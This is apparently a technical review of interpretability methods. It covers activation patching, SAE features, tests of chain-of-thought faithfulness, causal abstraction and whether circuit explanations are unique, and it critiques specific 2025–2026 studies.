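The diagonal patch creates the activation (0, 1), although both prompts have 0 in the second coordinate. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common methods also produce unusual activations: adding the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and patching with a version of DAS. These activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones differ from one another.

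This is harmless if the change lies entirely in directions that later layers ignore, because the output stays the same. It can mislead if the altered activation switches on parts of the network that would otherwise stay inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which inputs of class A activate one of two hidden units and never a third. They then added the average difference between the classes to an input of class B. The network answered "A", as intended, but only because the third unit had switched on. In a different context, the same patch produced a third answer, "C". Someone who recorded only the first answer would count the patch as a success.

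A researcher can look for this by comparing the patched activations with natural ones, and by checking whether the patch activates units that are inactive on every natural example of the target class. Grant and colleagues also recommend repeating the patch in varied contexts, though no experiment can cover every context.

### Consequences for SAE features

An SAE feature is less prone to the dormant-pathway problem than a DAS direction, because an SAE is trained to reconstruct natural activations rather than to change an answer. In the two-dimensional example, both activations lie along the first coordinate, so a well-trained SAE would be unlikely to learn the diagonal. But real dictionaries contain inaccurate directions, and a researcher who tests thousands of features and keeps the one with the largest effect is also selecting for directions whose patching effects overstate their role in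 the model's normal computation.

The problem can also arise in an SAE for a separate reason. DAS uses the same direction to measure the difference between two runs and to write it. An SAE measures with its encoder and writes with its decoder, and the two can point in different directions. A feature's activation value could therefore depend on something later layers don't use, while its decoder direction changes something they do use. None of these papers tests SAE features for this combination.

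For an SAE on MLP neurons, the check has to start with the encoder, because removing the ignored part of the decoder direction would not change the MLP's output. A researcher can remove the ignored part of the activation, then run the encoder on what remains to recompute the feature. If the feature no longer differs between the clean and corrupted runs, the original difference came from activity that the rest of the model never receives.

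The size of the change matters for every SAE. Setting a feature to its value in a matched run is safer than setting it to an extreme, such as the doubled maximum that Galichin and colleagues added when steering. According to Grant and colleagues, some experiments by Lindsey and colleagues multiplied feature values by as much as 15. Even a feature's ordinary value can be abnormal in a new context, because features that usually occur together may no longer match. Patching the whole activation at the same site shows how large an effect the model itself produces there.

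## Patching a chain of thought: features and written steps

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can patch two things. They can take the SAE features that a chain-of-thought prompt activates and put them into a run that answers directly, or they can replace the activations behind one written step with those of a different step. Both designs aim to test whether a chain of thought is *faithful*, meaning that the written steps help to produce the answer and don't just accompany it. The two designs support claims of very different strength.

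### Moving features between prompts

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, studied two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, on up to 1,000 GSM8K problems per condition. Each problem had two prompts. The chain-of-thought prompt started with three fixed worked examples, each solved step by step, and then gave the problem. The direct prompt gave only the problem. The experiment went as follows:

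1. Record the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, at layer 2.
2. Train one SAE on activations from the chain-of-thought prompts and another on activations from the direct prompts. The dictionaries have four or eight times as many features as the activation has dimensions, so the larger model has 10,240 or 20,480.
3. Encode both activations for a problem, and rank the features by how much their values differ.
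4. In the direct run, overwrite the top $K$ features with their chain-of-thought values, decode the result and let the model continue from there.
5. Measure the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

If $S$ is the set of chosen features, steps 4 and 5 are

$$z^{\text{patched}}_i = \begin{cases} z^{\text{CoT}}_i & i \in S \\ z^{\text{direct}}_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \Delta = \log p_{\text{patched}}(\text{answer}) - \log p_{\text{direct}}(\text{answer})$$

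In the 2.8B model, with the smaller dictionary, moving two features raised the log-probability of the correct answer by more than 2.5, making it about 12 times as likely. The gain shrank to about 1.8 as $K$ grew. With the larger dictionary, the gain fell from over 3.2 to about 2.4. In the 70M model, the same patches mostly lowered the log-probability, by as much as 8.

Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting produces features with a causal effect on the answer, but only in a large enough model. They called this a "clear scale threshold" in the first version of the abstract and "a clear contrast for these two scales" in the published version. The published wording is the strongest claim that results from two models can support.

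### Why random features did better

As a control, Chen and colleagues moved $K$ random features instead of the top $K$. In the 2.8B model, the random features often did better. In their example, "confidence" rose from 1.2 to 4.3. These numbers must be gains in log-probability, since a log-probability can't be positive. Chen and colleagues suggest that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features, which a ranking by size misses.

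That explanation has trouble with sparsity. According to the description of the set-up, the random features came uniformly from the full dictionary. Most features in a sparse code are zero in both runs, and replacing a zero with a zero does nothing. If 100 of the 10,240 features were active in either run, 82% of random draws of 20 features would include none of them. Those patches would move no information at all from the chain-of-thought prompt. (Other passages describe the draw as coming from features that the chain-of-thought prompt activates, which would avoid the problem.)

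Every patch also removes the reconstruction error, because the model continues from the decoded reconstruction. A run that decodes the direct activation without swapping any features would measure this effect by itself, but Chen and colleagues report no such run.

The results are consistent with a large effect of this kind. Nearly all the gain appears with two features patched, it shrinks as more are patched, and random features, which should alter the reconstruction least, raise performance most. A similar gain appears when features are moved from the *direct* prompt into the chain-of-thought run, which shouldn't help. In the 70M model with the larger dictionary, moving two features this way raised the log-probability of the correct answer by about 3.

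A worse copy of an activation can make the right answer more likely when the model is confidently wrong, because almost any disturbance that spreads its probability more evenly will raise the correct answer's share. This is only an inference about what happened, and the missing run would show whether it is right.

Chen and colleagues give no GSM8K accuracy for either model, which matters because a patch can count as a success even if the model still almost never gives the answer. A twelvefold increase, for example, could raise an answer's probability from one in a million to 12 in a million. Both models are small and have no training to follow instructions, so they probably solve few of these problems with either prompt.

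### What else differs between the two runs

Ranking features by how much they differ assumes that feature 17 in one run is the same feature as feature 17 in the other. Separately trained SAEs don't guarantee this. As with SAEs trained from different seeds, many features may have no counterpart, and those that do may be numbered differently. The paper and its appendix don't explain how the two dictionaries were matched. *Is Chain-of-Thought Faithfully Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (Chen, 2025), a master's thesis that reports the same experiments, doesn't explain it either. Its formulas swap features by number and decode them with a single matrix.

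One SAE may have encoded both prompts during patching. The feature numbers would then match across prompts, but the SAE would be reconstructing a kind of prompt it wasn't trained on, which makes a large reconstruction error more likely. If each prompt had its own SAE, the patch wrote values from one SAE's features into unrelated features of the other, and the "chain-of-thought features" were close to arbitrary directions.

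The prompts are also poorly matched, because the three worked examples add solved problems and a format for the reply, and they make the prompt much longer. A better control would keep the three examples but give only their final answers, so that the prompts differed mainly in the written steps. Chen and colleagues also capped the input at 256 tokens, which three worked examples plus a new problem could plausibly exceed. If the software cut off the end, it would have removed part of the new problem.

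The most basic limitation is that the patch changes activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning about the problem. It can test whether worked examples leave something useful in an early layer, but not whether the steps the model then writes affect its answer.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge part of this, listing as limitations that they patched only the last token, didn't trace effects through the reasoning, and used only small models. They add that the experiments cover only layer 2 and can't explain how the effect travels through the model. They chose that layer because earlier work had found SAE features easier to interpret in early layers.

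Interpretability was low even in the 2.8B model. GPT-3.5-turbo described 50 features from each SAE and predicted their activations from the descriptions. Each feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The average was 0.056 for chain-of-thought features and −0.013 for direct ones. The difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.004$), but a correlation of 0.056 accounts for only about 0.3% of the variation, so the typical description was almost useless for predicting activations. GPT-3.5-turbo may have been bad at the task. Either way, the scores don't support the claim that chain-of-thought prompting gives the model "semantically coherent" features.

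### Removing shared features instead

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, avoid several of these problems. They use a single published SAE for both runs, so the feature numbering is the same. The model wrote the chain of thought about the question at hand. They also subtract features from the original activation and leave the reconstruction error in place.

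One study records the activation at the answer position twice, once when the model answers directly and once after its own chain of thought. If the two runs give the same answer, the study then finds the features active in both, removes them from the direct run, and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. The experiments cover five models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and four sets of questions, including GSM8K.

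Removing the shared features lowered the probability substantially. Removing the same number of random features that were active in only one run had almost no effect, even when they were chosen so that the removed vector was about as long as the one for the shared features. This is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found with random features, and this design is much cleaner. The effect of removing the shared features generally peaked in the middle to late layers, so layer 2 looks like an unpromising place to search.

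But the shared features may have little to do with reasoning. Removing the same number of the strongest features from the direct run had a slightly larger effect, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that shared features are nearly as important as the strongest ones. The two sets may instead largely overlap, because a strong feature such as "a number comes next" would be active at the answer position with or without a chain of thought. Removing it would make any answer less likely. A useful control would be to remove features shared with the chain of thought for a *different* question of the same type. If that had as large an effect, the effect would have nothing to do with the reasoning about this question.

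Wang and colleagues also found that overlap only weakly predicts influence. When the two activations were more similar than the median, the chance of an above-median effect was only 8% higher, in relative terms, than the base rate.

### Replacing one written step

Both of these studies measure a change in the probability of an answer the model already had some chance of giving. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) instead built each patch so that a particular new answer should follow.

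Their problems are chains of lookups in a list of facts about invented names, so the model can't answer from memory. Here is a made-up item in their format, with three lookups:

- The mentor of Blicket is Dorvel.
- The rival of Dorvel is Grunkum.
- The patron of Grunkum is Selwit.
- The patron of Tammock is Porrin.

The model must name the patron of the rival of Blicket's mentor. It is instructed to state each intermediate result, so it writes Dorvel as step 1, Grunkum as step 2 and Selwit as step 3, then answers "Selwit". The answer doesn't depend on the fourth fact.

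To test step 2, the researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Change one fact in the prompt, so that the rival of Dorvel is Tammock. The model now writes Tammock as step 2.
2. Save the residual stream at the tokens of "Tammock" in that step, at one layer.
3. Return to the original prompt and the original text up to the end of step 2. Overwrite the activations at the tokens of "Grunkum" with the saved ones.
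4. Let the model write the rest.

Dorvel's rival is still Grunkum in the original list, and step 2 still contains the word "Grunkum". The patch has changed only the activations at that word. If the model takes its next step from those activations, it should look up Tammock's patron and answer "Porrin". If it answers "Selwit", the patch had no effect on the answer. Any other name would mean that the patch disrupted the computation without passing on its content.

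Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane made 250 problems with two to six lookups and tested every step. Qwen3-4B solved 224 of them in the required format. The table shows how often the model gave the predicted answer.

| Intervention | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Edit the name in the written step | 88.2% |
| Patch the name in the list of facts | 83% |
| Patch the written step at layer 4 | 78.3% |
| Patch the written step at layer 8 | 76.9% |
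| Patch the same activations into a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |

The 76.9% comes from 851 patches, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. This is strong evidence that, in most cases, the name the model wrote down affects the answer through the activations at that position. The random-position control matters because the saved activations carry the new name wherever they are inserted. Inserting them at a random position sometimes produced the target answer too, but much less often. By layer 20 of 36, the patch no longer had an effect, so later tokens must get the name from earlier layers.

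The rate includes some easy cases. The last written step states the final answer, so changing it tests only whether the model copies a name from one line to the next. These last steps make up a quarter of all steps in the 250 problems and half of the steps in the two-lookup problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane don't report separate results for them. A rate for the earlier steps alone would be better evidence about reasoning.

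The paper also describes patching the list of facts as an upper bound on what a patch could achieve, and says that patching a written step reaches about 96% of that bound. Its own figures give 93% at layer 8 and 94% at layer 4. The bound isn't really an upper bound, since editing the text does better.

### Is editing the text a weaker test?

Researchers usually test a chain of thought by editing a step and letting the model continue. On the same items, editing produced the predicted answer 11.4 percentage points more often than the layer 8 patch did. Only the edit worked in 111 cases, and only the patch worked in 14. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how faithful the reasoning is.

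But editing a word is also a causal intervention, and in a transformer it amounts to a patch before the first layer. A written word enters the model only through the starting vectors of its tokens, so replacing "Grunkum" with "Tammock" replaces those vectors and everything computed from them. With a patch at layer 8, attention heads in the first eight layers can still pass information about the original "Grunkum" to later positions.

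The results then form a sequence, from 88.2% before the first layer to 78.3% at layer 4, 76.9% at layer 8 and no effect by layer 20. On this view, the 11-point gap exists at least partly because the patch came too late to change some of the influence. Technical problems could also account for some of the gap. For example, when the two names have different numbers of tokens, the patch covers only part of the longer one. A gap between the two tests therefore doesn't measure unfaithfulness.

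Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recognise the overlap between the two methods. They chose layer 8 for their main result because patches in earlier layers come close to swapping the token itself. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because an activation at layer 8 may still mostly represent which word is present. The patch can show that the model uses the *name* at that position, but not whether the activation also marks the name as the result of step 2.

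### Longer problems and a smaller model

For Qwen3-4B, the rate stayed between 75% and 79% however many lookups the problem had. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it was 54.8% overall and fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane interpret this drop as the weaker model's reasoning turning into mere narration as problems get harder.

A simpler explanation is that the model gets some of the remaining lookups wrong after the patch. Suppose it always follows the changed step but gets each later lookup right only 80% of the time. Averaged over every choice of step to patch, it would reach the predicted answer in 90% of cases with two lookups and 61% with six. The rate would drop by almost a third even though the model relied on every written step.

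The text-editing results fit this explanation. They were 9 to 19 points higher than the patching results at every length, so they must also have dropped steeply, to less than 50% at six lookups. Checking whether the *next* written step changes as predicted would distinguish the two explanations, because that step requires only one correct lookup. The smaller model solved just 120 of the 250 problems in the required format, so its results rest on less data.

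The study is also limited to two small models from one family, always choosing the most likely next token, and to an artificial task where each step is a lookup in a visible list. The list forces the model to work through the chain, or at least makes guessing useless, whereas a model solving an ordinary maths problem has other ways to reach the answer.

### When the model can check the step

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) chose a task where the model may not need its written steps. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, added pairs of three-digit numbers, writing out steps such as "204 + 400 = 604". The researchers changed a digit in one step and recorded whether the next result changed to match. On average, the next result matched the change only 39.3% of the time.

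Even when Kang and colleagues changed the final sum just before the model had to copy it, the model gave the original sum about half the time. They infer that in those cases the model had already determined the answer independently of the chain of thought. That doesn't follow, because the two numbers in the last addition were still correct, and the model could have added them again instead of copying the changed sum.

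They then patched one of the steps at each layer in turn. Patches at layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the changed result, while earlier and later patches mostly left the original result. In Qwen3-4B, by contrast, the earliest intervention worked best. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model's early layers detect a number that doesn't fit, and later computation then avoids it. A patch in the middle layers would come too late to be detected.

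When the model continued freely after an edit, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of the 60 continuations labelled by hand. A return to the right answer is therefore weak evidence that the model had been ignoring its written steps. It may have used them normally and stopped only when one of them was wrong. Text editing can therefore understate how much a model relies on its steps. Whether it understates or overstates this reliance probably depends on how easily the model can detect the change.

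### Measures of damage

*Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) reports a result that seems to directly contradict the lookup study. Qwen3-4B scored 0.0000 for reliance on its chain of thought on 20 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several facts.

Their score compares two kinds of damage. $\Delta_{\text{CoT}}$ is how far the log-probability of the answer falls when they replace the activations at the chain-of-thought tokens with activations from a prompt that has no chain of thought. $\Delta_{\text{control}}$ is the fall when they do the same at random other tokens. Leaving out some safeguards against tiny numbers, the score is

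$$\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{CoT}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{CoT}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

If the falls are 2.0 and 0.5, the score is 0.6. If they are 2.0 and 2.5, the score is 0, even though replacing the chain of thought lowered the log-probability a lot. A rise in the log-probability counts as a fall of zero.

The model didn't write the "chain of thought" in this experiment, which consisted of facts, sub-questions and evidence supplied with the dataset, followed by "Let's think step by step." For TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the prompt contained that phrase but no reasoning. The near-zero scores on TruthfulQA show that replacing the activations at a stock phrase makes little difference, but Sathyanarayanan and colleagues interpret them as a warning that models' explanations may be unfaithful.

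The patch is hard to interpret. It copies activations from the same token positions in a much shorter prompt, so position 20 can be the middle of a supporting fact in one prompt and the final answer in the other. Many positions in the longer prompt have no counterpart, and the paper doesn't explain what happens to them. Both prompts also contain the answer, so a patch that is supposed to make the answer less likely could insert it.

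The two results therefore largely don't conflict. One study tests whether the model uses a name it has just written, while the other tests whether damaging supplied text has more effect than damage elsewhere. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues caution that a low score in one layer can mean that the information has already moved to other positions, which fits the lookup study, where the patching effect disappears by layer 20. Such movement wouldn't explain a score of zero in every layer, but the problems with the patch might.

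*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also measures damage, but by editing text. The researchers corrupt one written step, delete everything after it, and measure how much of the correct answer's lead over the best alternative disappears. On arithmetic problems from GSM8K, two of the three models lost over 96% of that lead. This result agrees with the lookup study's finding that written steps often matter.

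Ye and colleagues also report that a step's influence peaks 70–85% of the way through the chain and then decays, but the peaks in their table range from 63% to 100%. In two of the nine cases, the peak is the last step, so there is no decay to see. They acknowledge that deleting the later steps makes a small effect ambiguous, because the model may not use the corrupted step or the earlier steps may already have been enough.

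Ye and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. The model was 99% accurate, but corrupting a step of its written reasoning increased the correct answer's lead by 52.5% on average. They call this "anti-faithful" and conclude that the written reasoning is a rationalisation of an answer the model already has.

A model that relies on its steps could produce the same result. Suppose Sam is a zumpus, the question is whether Sam is a wumpus, and the correct answer is no. One of the sample corruptions changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". A model that used the corrupted step would become more confident that Sam isn't a wumpus, because the step, though false, supports the right answer. To interpret a rise or fall in confidence, we need to know which answer the corrupted step implies.

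### Why a predicted answer is better evidence

If a patch produces the specific answer that researchers predicted, as in the swap from Texas to California, the result rules out more rival explanations than a change in probability does. Controls can exclude those explanations one at a time, but the experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that it is easy to miss one.

There is no reason to expect general damage to produce "Porrin" in particular. In the lookup study, up to 19% of patches to a written step changed the answer to something other than the target. A measure of damage would count these as evidence that the step matters, while the flip-to-target rate counts them as failures. The rate still needs a baseline, since the model could tend to give the target name anyway. Here, patching the written step produced the target about seven times as often as patching a random position.

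The 76.9% is good evidence that the written step carries a name and that later steps use it, but it isn't evidence for any particular procedure. The model might find Porrin by searching the list for "Tammock", or it might have linked Tammock to Porrin while reading the list and then recalled the link. Both would produce the same answer after the same patch. We also can't learn from this result how the model arrived at "Grunkum", because a patch at step 2 can only affect what comes after it.

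The model may even work out the whole chain before writing step 1. In an ordinary run, that hidden result and the written steps would agree, and either could produce "Selwit". The patch makes them disagree. The output "Porrin" shows that the model follows the written step when the two conflict, but not how much it depends on that step when they agree.

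## From a causal location to a mechanism

The patches to written steps show that a name at one position affects the answer, but not how the model gets from that name to the next. To turn a location like this into a mechanism, a researcher has to supply four more things. For the Dallas question, they could be:

- *Named quantities.* One site carries the state, and another carries the requested property, a capital.
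- *An order.* The model identifies the state before it arrives at the answer.
- *A rule.* The state and the property together determine the answer, including for other states and other properties.
- *Predictions for combined changes.* Replacing Texas with California should give "Sacramento", and replacing "capital" with "flower" should give "Bluebonnet". Making both replacements at once should give "poppy", which neither produces alone.

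An account that is wrong about how the two quantities combine could pass both single tests and still fail the combined one.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

*Causal abstraction* formally defines what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. The algorithm consists of variables and rules that connect them, and a mapping assigns each variable to a part of the network. The algorithm abstracts the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, develops the theory for neural networks.

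Researchers usually test this with *interchange interventions*, which are activation patches whose results they compare with the algorithm's. The network $N$ processes a base input $b$, but with the activation $h$ at one site taken from a source input $s$. The algorithm $A$ processes the same base input, with the matching variable $v$ taken from the same source. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of $n$ such pairs on which the two outputs agree:

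$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\,N(b_i;\; h \leftarrow h(s_i)) = A(b_i;\; v \leftarrow v(s_i))\,\big]$$

If the accuracy is 100%, the algorithm abstracts the network exactly, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). A lower score measures how good the approximation is. In practice, the score covers only the tested pairs. It can also be high for a site that does nothing, if the variable has the same value in both inputs of most pairs, so that the predicted answer is the original one.

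Suppose a model adds three numbers, $x + y + z$, and the hypothesis is that one site stores the sum of the first two. The base input is (2, 3, 4), which adds up to 9, and the source input is (5, 1, 8), which adds up to 14. The answer after the swap depends on what the site carries:

| The site carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| $x$ only | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| $y$ only | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
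| $y + z$ | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| The total | 14 |
| Nothing that the model uses | 9 |

An answer of 10 counts against every rival in the table. But a site that carried $x$ and $y$ separately would also give 10, since 5 + 1 + 4 = 10. Swapping the whole site can't distinguish this from a site that carries only the sum, because the correct answer depends on $x$ and $y$ only through their sum. The researcher has to patch parts of the site instead. If swapping some part gives 12, that part carries $x$ by itself. If no part gives 12, the site may carry only the sum, or the search may have missed the right part.

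The researcher can test the rule by combining two swaps. Replacing the sum with its value from (5, 1, 8) and $z$ with its value from a third input, (0, 2, 9), should give 6 + 9 = 15, which is not the answer to any of the three inputs. To test the order, the researcher can swap only the sum while holding a later site, which supposedly carries the total, at its base value. The answer should then be 9, as it was for the base input. If it is 10, the sum also reaches the output by a route that bypasses the later site.

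### Tests of a whole circuit

A *circuit* is the set of components that supposedly carries out a task. The study that assigned 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small to the names task used three criteria to judge a circuit. An example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why one criterion is not enough. A model copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1.

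- *Faithfulness* requires the circuit to behave like the whole model when everything outside it is ablated. A alone passes, B alone passes, and so do A and B together.
- *Completeness* requires the circuit and the whole model to stay alike when the same parts are removed from both. Without A, the whole model still works through B, but a circuit consisting only of A has nothing left. So A alone fails, as does B alone.
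- *Minimality* requires every component to matter, at least after some others have been removed. The pair passes, because removing A makes a difference once B is gone.

A and B tie for the smallest faithful circuit, so choosing by size wouldn't work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that intervening on single components breaks the tie. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets B to 1, the whole model outputs 1, but a circuit consisting only of A predicts 0.

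Testing completeness takes a lot of computation because, as with A and B, removing components one at a time may not show what removing them together would do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of patching a set of components is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term for every group of two or more. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible groups, so researchers can check only a sample.

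*Causal scrubbing* tests a hypothesis by replacing activations in ways that shouldn't change the model's output if the hypothesis is right. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) calls these replacements "behavior-preserving resampling interventions". In the addition example, the researcher could replace the site's activation for (2, 3, 4) with the one for (4, 1, 9), because the first two numbers add up to 5 in both. The answer should still be 9. If the site carried only $x$, the answer would change to 11. Components that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant get activations from random inputs.

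A vague hypothesis passes this test too easily. If someone claims only that the site depends on the whole input, the test allows replacements only between identical inputs, which can't change anything. A pass is better evidence when the hypothesis allows replacements between very different inputs.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether such criteria pick out a single explanation. They used networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

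A network could compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. It could instead check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output 1 if it finds either. These procedures have different intermediate steps, so they are different mechanisms.

Méloux and colleagues ran every circuit in the network with everything else removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of 536 per circuit. One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose, for example, that its activation is 0 when neither input is 1, 0.5 when one is, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.25 counts as "on", and AND if the threshold is 0.75.

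They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that matched them. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

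A wrong explanation can fit XOR unusually easily, because the task has only four distinct inputs (apart from added noise) and a one-bit answer. A wrong explanation of the Dallas question would have to predict "Sacramento" out of thousands of possible words. The XOR counts therefore probably overstate how many explanations would survive a good set of tests on a language model.

The enumeration provides counterexamples, not a general proof. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The proof starts from the number of possible circuits, which grows exponentially with the number of connections. For example, 100 connections have about $10^{30}$ subsets. With so many, some very different subsets must add up to nearly the same final vector. If the model's answer leads the alternatives by a clear margin, the small difference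 between these vectors can't change the answer.

Experiments on pretrained models give conflicting evidence about how much this matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the statistics of the inputs while keeping the task the same, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The resulting circuits had different structures but were functionally interchangeable, so they may be several samples of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable, in which case the analyst's choices partly determine what the study finds. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three model families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

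One reply is that explanations don't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that several can be useful if the goal is to predict or control a model. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to suppress a behaviour, but it doesn't help someone who claims that the model reasons in one way rather than another.

Having several explanations can also be harmless when they describe the same process at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a circuit is always a trivial interpretation of itself, and that interpretations can't be unique because they depend on the chosen level of abstraction. For example, "Dallas leads to Texas, which leads to Austin" and a description of every neuron involved can both be true.

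The difficult cases are explanations at the same level that contradict each other. The best response is to run an intervention for which they predict different results, as with setting B to 1. Passing a fixed list of tests can't establish that an explanation is the only one, but each test that rules out a rival strengthens the explanation that remains.

### A flexible mapping can match almost anything

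The other theoretical problem is the mapping between the network and the algorithm. DAS learns a linear mapping, which rotates the activation into new coordinates before the swap and back afterwards. The definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear mappings, as long as they can be reversed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if reversibility is the only restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task.

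Their assumptions include that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer has some activation for each possible output, and that the algorithm's steps can fit into the network's layers in order. The proof builds the mapping one layer at a time:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can. There is therefore a way to recode the activations so that every single coordinate identifies the complete input.
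2. Choose one coordinate to stand for the algorithm's variable. Because that coordinate identifies the input, a lookup table can convert it into the variable's value, whatever the variable is.
3. Swap the coordinate between two runs. If no input produces the new combination of coordinates, the mapping is free to translate it back into any unused activation. Choose one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

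In the addition example, one such mapping could produce 10 and seem to confirm that the site stores $x + y$, while another could produce 11 and seem to confirm that the same site stores $y + z$. Both results would come from the mapping rather than from anything the network normally does.

Sutter and colleagues then showed that training can find mappings of this kind. One of their tasks is to judge whether two pairs of items agree, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. On a small network with random weights, their most flexible mapping reached over 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

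They also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the names task. The proposed algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models had learned the task, but non-linear mappings reached near-perfect accuracy on randomly weighted models of every size. These random models couldn't do the task, so their match with the algorithm wasn't evidence of a mechanism for doing it.

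Practical mappings still have limits. On the task with pairs, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that stores a copy of the first item. None of their mappings did better than about 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the non-linear mapping being too small.

The simplest reply is to allow only linear mappings. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's performance during training, and came close to 100% only at the end. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't use it to formally justify preferring linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained language model. That makes the restriction sensible for now, though researchers who search only with linear methods are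 unlikely to find such a variable.

A linear mapping can also mislead, as the dormant pathways found by Makelov and colleagues show. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that some linear mappings connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the proposed variable. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject ended up controlling whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations are more restrictive but failed on tasks that needed a more flexible mapping.

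Testing on new inputs is a better reply, provided that they include names or other entities that weren't used to fit the mapping. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. The same type of mapping had done well on unseen sentences that used names from its training data, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed the problem. For the Dallas question, a fair test would use states left out of the fitting.

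Researchers can also repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model, or fix the mapping before looking at any swaps. When they patch a whole activation, the mapping is already fixed because none is learned.

### Modular addition: two procedures with the same representation

The most complete account of a mechanism comes from studies of very small transformers that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. In this work, summarised by Lindsey and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that one-layer transformers represent the numbers as points on circles. Nanda and colleagues proposed that the models add the numbers using a procedure now known as Clock, and Zhong and colleagues found that some architectures use a different one, called Pizza.

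Take a 12-hour dial, on which 9 + 5 = 2. The number 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Clock adds the angles to get 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. A network can do this by multiplying coordinates, because

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Pizza averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 9 and 5 is halfway from the centre to 7 o'clock. The midpoint of 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, is at 1 o'clock, on the opposite side. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the line through 1 and 7, so the line identifies the answer.

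The procedures make different predictions about pairs with the same answer. Clock gives equally strong signals for all of them. In Pizza, the signal gets weaker as the two numbers get farther apart, and it disappears for 4 and 10, whose midpoint is the centre of the dial. (Real networks use several circles, with the numbers in different orders, which can fill such gaps.)

Both procedures use the circle, so finding it is evidence about what the network represents, but not yet about its mechanism. Nanda and colleagues traced the procedure in the network's weights and checked it with ablations. Their work describes a mechanism, with named quantities and an explicit rule, but only for a tiny network that performs one artificial task.

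### Arithmetic in language models: rotation or many heuristics

There are two competing accounts of how large language models do ordinary addition. According to Lindsey and colleagues' summary, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers on a helix and use the Clock procedure to add them. Nikankin and colleagues instead describe a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons recognise patterns in the two numbers and promote matching answers.

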